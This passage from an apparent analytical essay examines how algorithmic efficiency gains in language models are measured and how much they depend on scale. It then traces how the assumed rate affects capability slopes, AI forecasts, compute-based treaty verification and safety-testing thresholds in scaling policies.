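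Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They first removed individual improvements from a small modern Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from the LSTM (the leading design before the Transformer), gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain. Even with generous allowances for better data, tokenizers and mixtures of experts, the total stayed below 100-fold, far short of 22,000.

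They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each:

L − 1.9 = A × C^−a

Here 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove. The exponent a was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers. If two methods have the same exponent, one always needs the same multiple of the other's compute. With different exponents, the multiple changes with scale. Setting the two losses equal and solving for compute gives

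efficiency gain ∝ C_LSTM^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C_LSTM^0.28

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. In the experiments, this advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target loss was lowered. If this trend continues up to typical 2023 training budgets of about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a 352-fold gain.

The other large gain that depends on scale came from the Chinchilla paper's advice on dividing compute between parameters and text. The earlier advice of Kaplan and colleagues wastes little compute in a small training run but more and more as runs get larger. At 2023 compute budgets, switching to the Chinchilla advice gave a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplying the two scale-dependent gains by another 2.6, from improvements that help equally at all scales, gives a total of about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent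 changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOPs, the same calculation gives a total of only about 20-fold.

Different baselines give different, equally correct rates of algorithmic progress per year. Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers, then spend ten years training ever larger Transformers without improving the design. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs would still rise every year. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts Transformers trained on growing compute budgets. The gain grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two against ordinary Transformers, which means zero progress.

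Sanderson, Foley and colleagues had suggested in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) that major design changes might help more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues report their estimates as 20- to 50-fold for the switch to Transformers at around 10^19 FLOPs, and only about 1.7-fold for some smaller changes, such as a better way of encoding word order. The pattern is similar, though the gains apply to different amounts of compute.

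Some improvements may have no multiplier. If the older method stops improving before it reaches the newer one's performance, C_ref is infinite. For example, no amount of training on text would enable a text-only model to describe a photograph. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts image handling, tool use and reinforcement learning in this category. Researchers can still find tasks on which the old and new methods are comparable, but the result applies only to those tasks. Epoch AI did this when it valued early reasoning training at roughly ten times the pre-training compute.

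### How much of the objection survives

The weakest part of Gundlach and colleagues' argument is the extrapolation. They ran their experiments on compute budgets more than ten thousand times smaller than those of 2023, and extrapolating that far magnifies small errors in an exponent. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% up or down, holding the curve fixed at 10^16 FLOPs, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning, since far fewer people have tried to scale them.

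The experiments didn't test better data or post-training either, and Epoch AI suspects that better data is the main source of recent progress. In its review, it compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency had grown 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which seems far more than their differences in design could explain. Developers have meanwhile replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered and synthetic text. Epoch AI also points out that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms alone can't explain.

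The 2024 researchers also considered this problem. Some of the formulas they tried let the scaling exponents change over time, and these predicted losses almost as well as the one they chose, so they couldn't tell from their data whether the exponents had changed.

The correction seems meaningful if the researcher states the reference method, the scale and the test. A universal rate is much harder to defend. A rate estimated for 2012 to 2023 is especially doubtful for the persuasion study, because almost all of its models came after both of the big scale-dependent changes. Any efficiency differences between these models probably come from data, post-training and many small improvements, and the older rate may not apply to those.

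### What the correction does to a slope

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it grows ninefold in two years. On a base-10 logarithmic scale of effective compute, this moves a model released two years after another 2 × log10(3), or 0.95 units, further from the earlier one. Suppose the later model also has ten times the training compute and is 1.59 percentage points more persuasive. The next table shows how the slope between the two models depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress.

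| Assumed gain per year | Extra distance after two years | Total distance | Slope per order of magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 1.59 pp |
| 1.5 times | 0.35 | 1.35 | 1.18 pp |
| 3 times | 0.95 | 1.95 | 0.81 pp |
| 10 times | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.53 pp |
| 60 times | 3.56 | 4.56 | 0.35 pp |

A smaller slope isn't necessarily more accurate. Suppose two models are released in the same year, with 10^23 and 10^24 FLOPs, and two more are released two years later, with 10^24 and 10^25. Methods become three times as efficient each year. In the first row below, persuasiveness rises by 1 pp for each tenfold increase in efficiency-adjusted compute. In the second, better methods don't affect persuasiveness, and it rises by 1 pp for each tenfold increase in the operations performed.

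| What persuasion depends on | Slope fitted to plain compute | Slope fitted to adjusted compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency-adjusted compute | 1.48 pp | 1.00 pp |
| Operations performed | 1.00 pp | 0.61 pp |

If newer methods helped, leaving out the correction makes the slope too steep, and if they didn't, adding it makes the slope too flat. A researcher who doesn't know whether they helped can add release date to the regression as a separate variable. In this example, the regression would find a slope of 1.00 pp in both cases, and the date's effect would show whether newer methods helped. This avoids borrowing a rate from tests of mathematics or text prediction, but it only works if models of the same age differ in compute.

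The correction would barely affect the ten chat-tuned models in study 1 of the persuasion study. Alibaba and Meta released them within about six months of each other in 2024, so a rate of 3 times a year would shift them relative to one another by at most 0.24 units, on a range of 3.7. The correction matters more for the commercial models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5 came out a little over two years apart and differ by 1.9 units of pre-training compute in the study's figures. The correction would widen that gap to about 3.0 units at 3 times a year and 4.2 units at 10 times, which would flatten an already shallow slope.

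### Forecasts and company rules

Forecasters use efficiency-adjusted compute because it combines two trends, more chips and better methods, into one. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* took its default rate of algorithmic progress, about 2.5 times a year, from image recognition and let users adjust it for other kinds of AI. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, relates AI capabilities to effective compute and calls the concept a simplification. The assumed rate of algorithmic progress can move a forecast by years. Ajeya Cotra's model of when AI might transform the world gave a median date of around 2050, and critics later argued that this was more than a decade too late because she had underestimated algorithmic progress.

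Cunningham and colleagues use efficiency and training compute as separate inputs to study whether AI could speed up its own development. In their model, AI systems improve algorithms, better algorithms produce better AI systems, and the process can accelerate without more compute if each step is strong enough. They estimate that such acceleration requires AI research to become at least 15% more productive for each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They roughly estimate the gain since coding agents arrived at 9% per point, though it seems to be rising.

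If most past algorithmic gains came from training larger models with a few good designs, researchers without more training compute would have made much less progress. A forecast that credits all the gains to research would then exaggerate what automated researchers could achieve without that compute. For this reason, Epoch AI's reviewer considers a rapid acceleration from software alone less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

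Better algorithms weaken any rule that sets a fixed limit on compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency to show how much hardware inspectors would need to monitor. At that rate, a model that required 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have required only about 1,000 in 2024. With a tenfold yearly gain, it would have required 100, and a treaty that covered only large clusters would have missed it.

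Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, used growth in effective compute to help decide when a model needed new safety tests. Suppose a company tests again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and its training compute stays constant. The next test would come after 15 months if better algorithms triple effective compute each year, or after 7 months if they increase it tenfold. The policy also estimated a threefold yearly gain from better post-training, but Epoch AI notes that Anthropic called this estimate informal and gave no reasoning for it.
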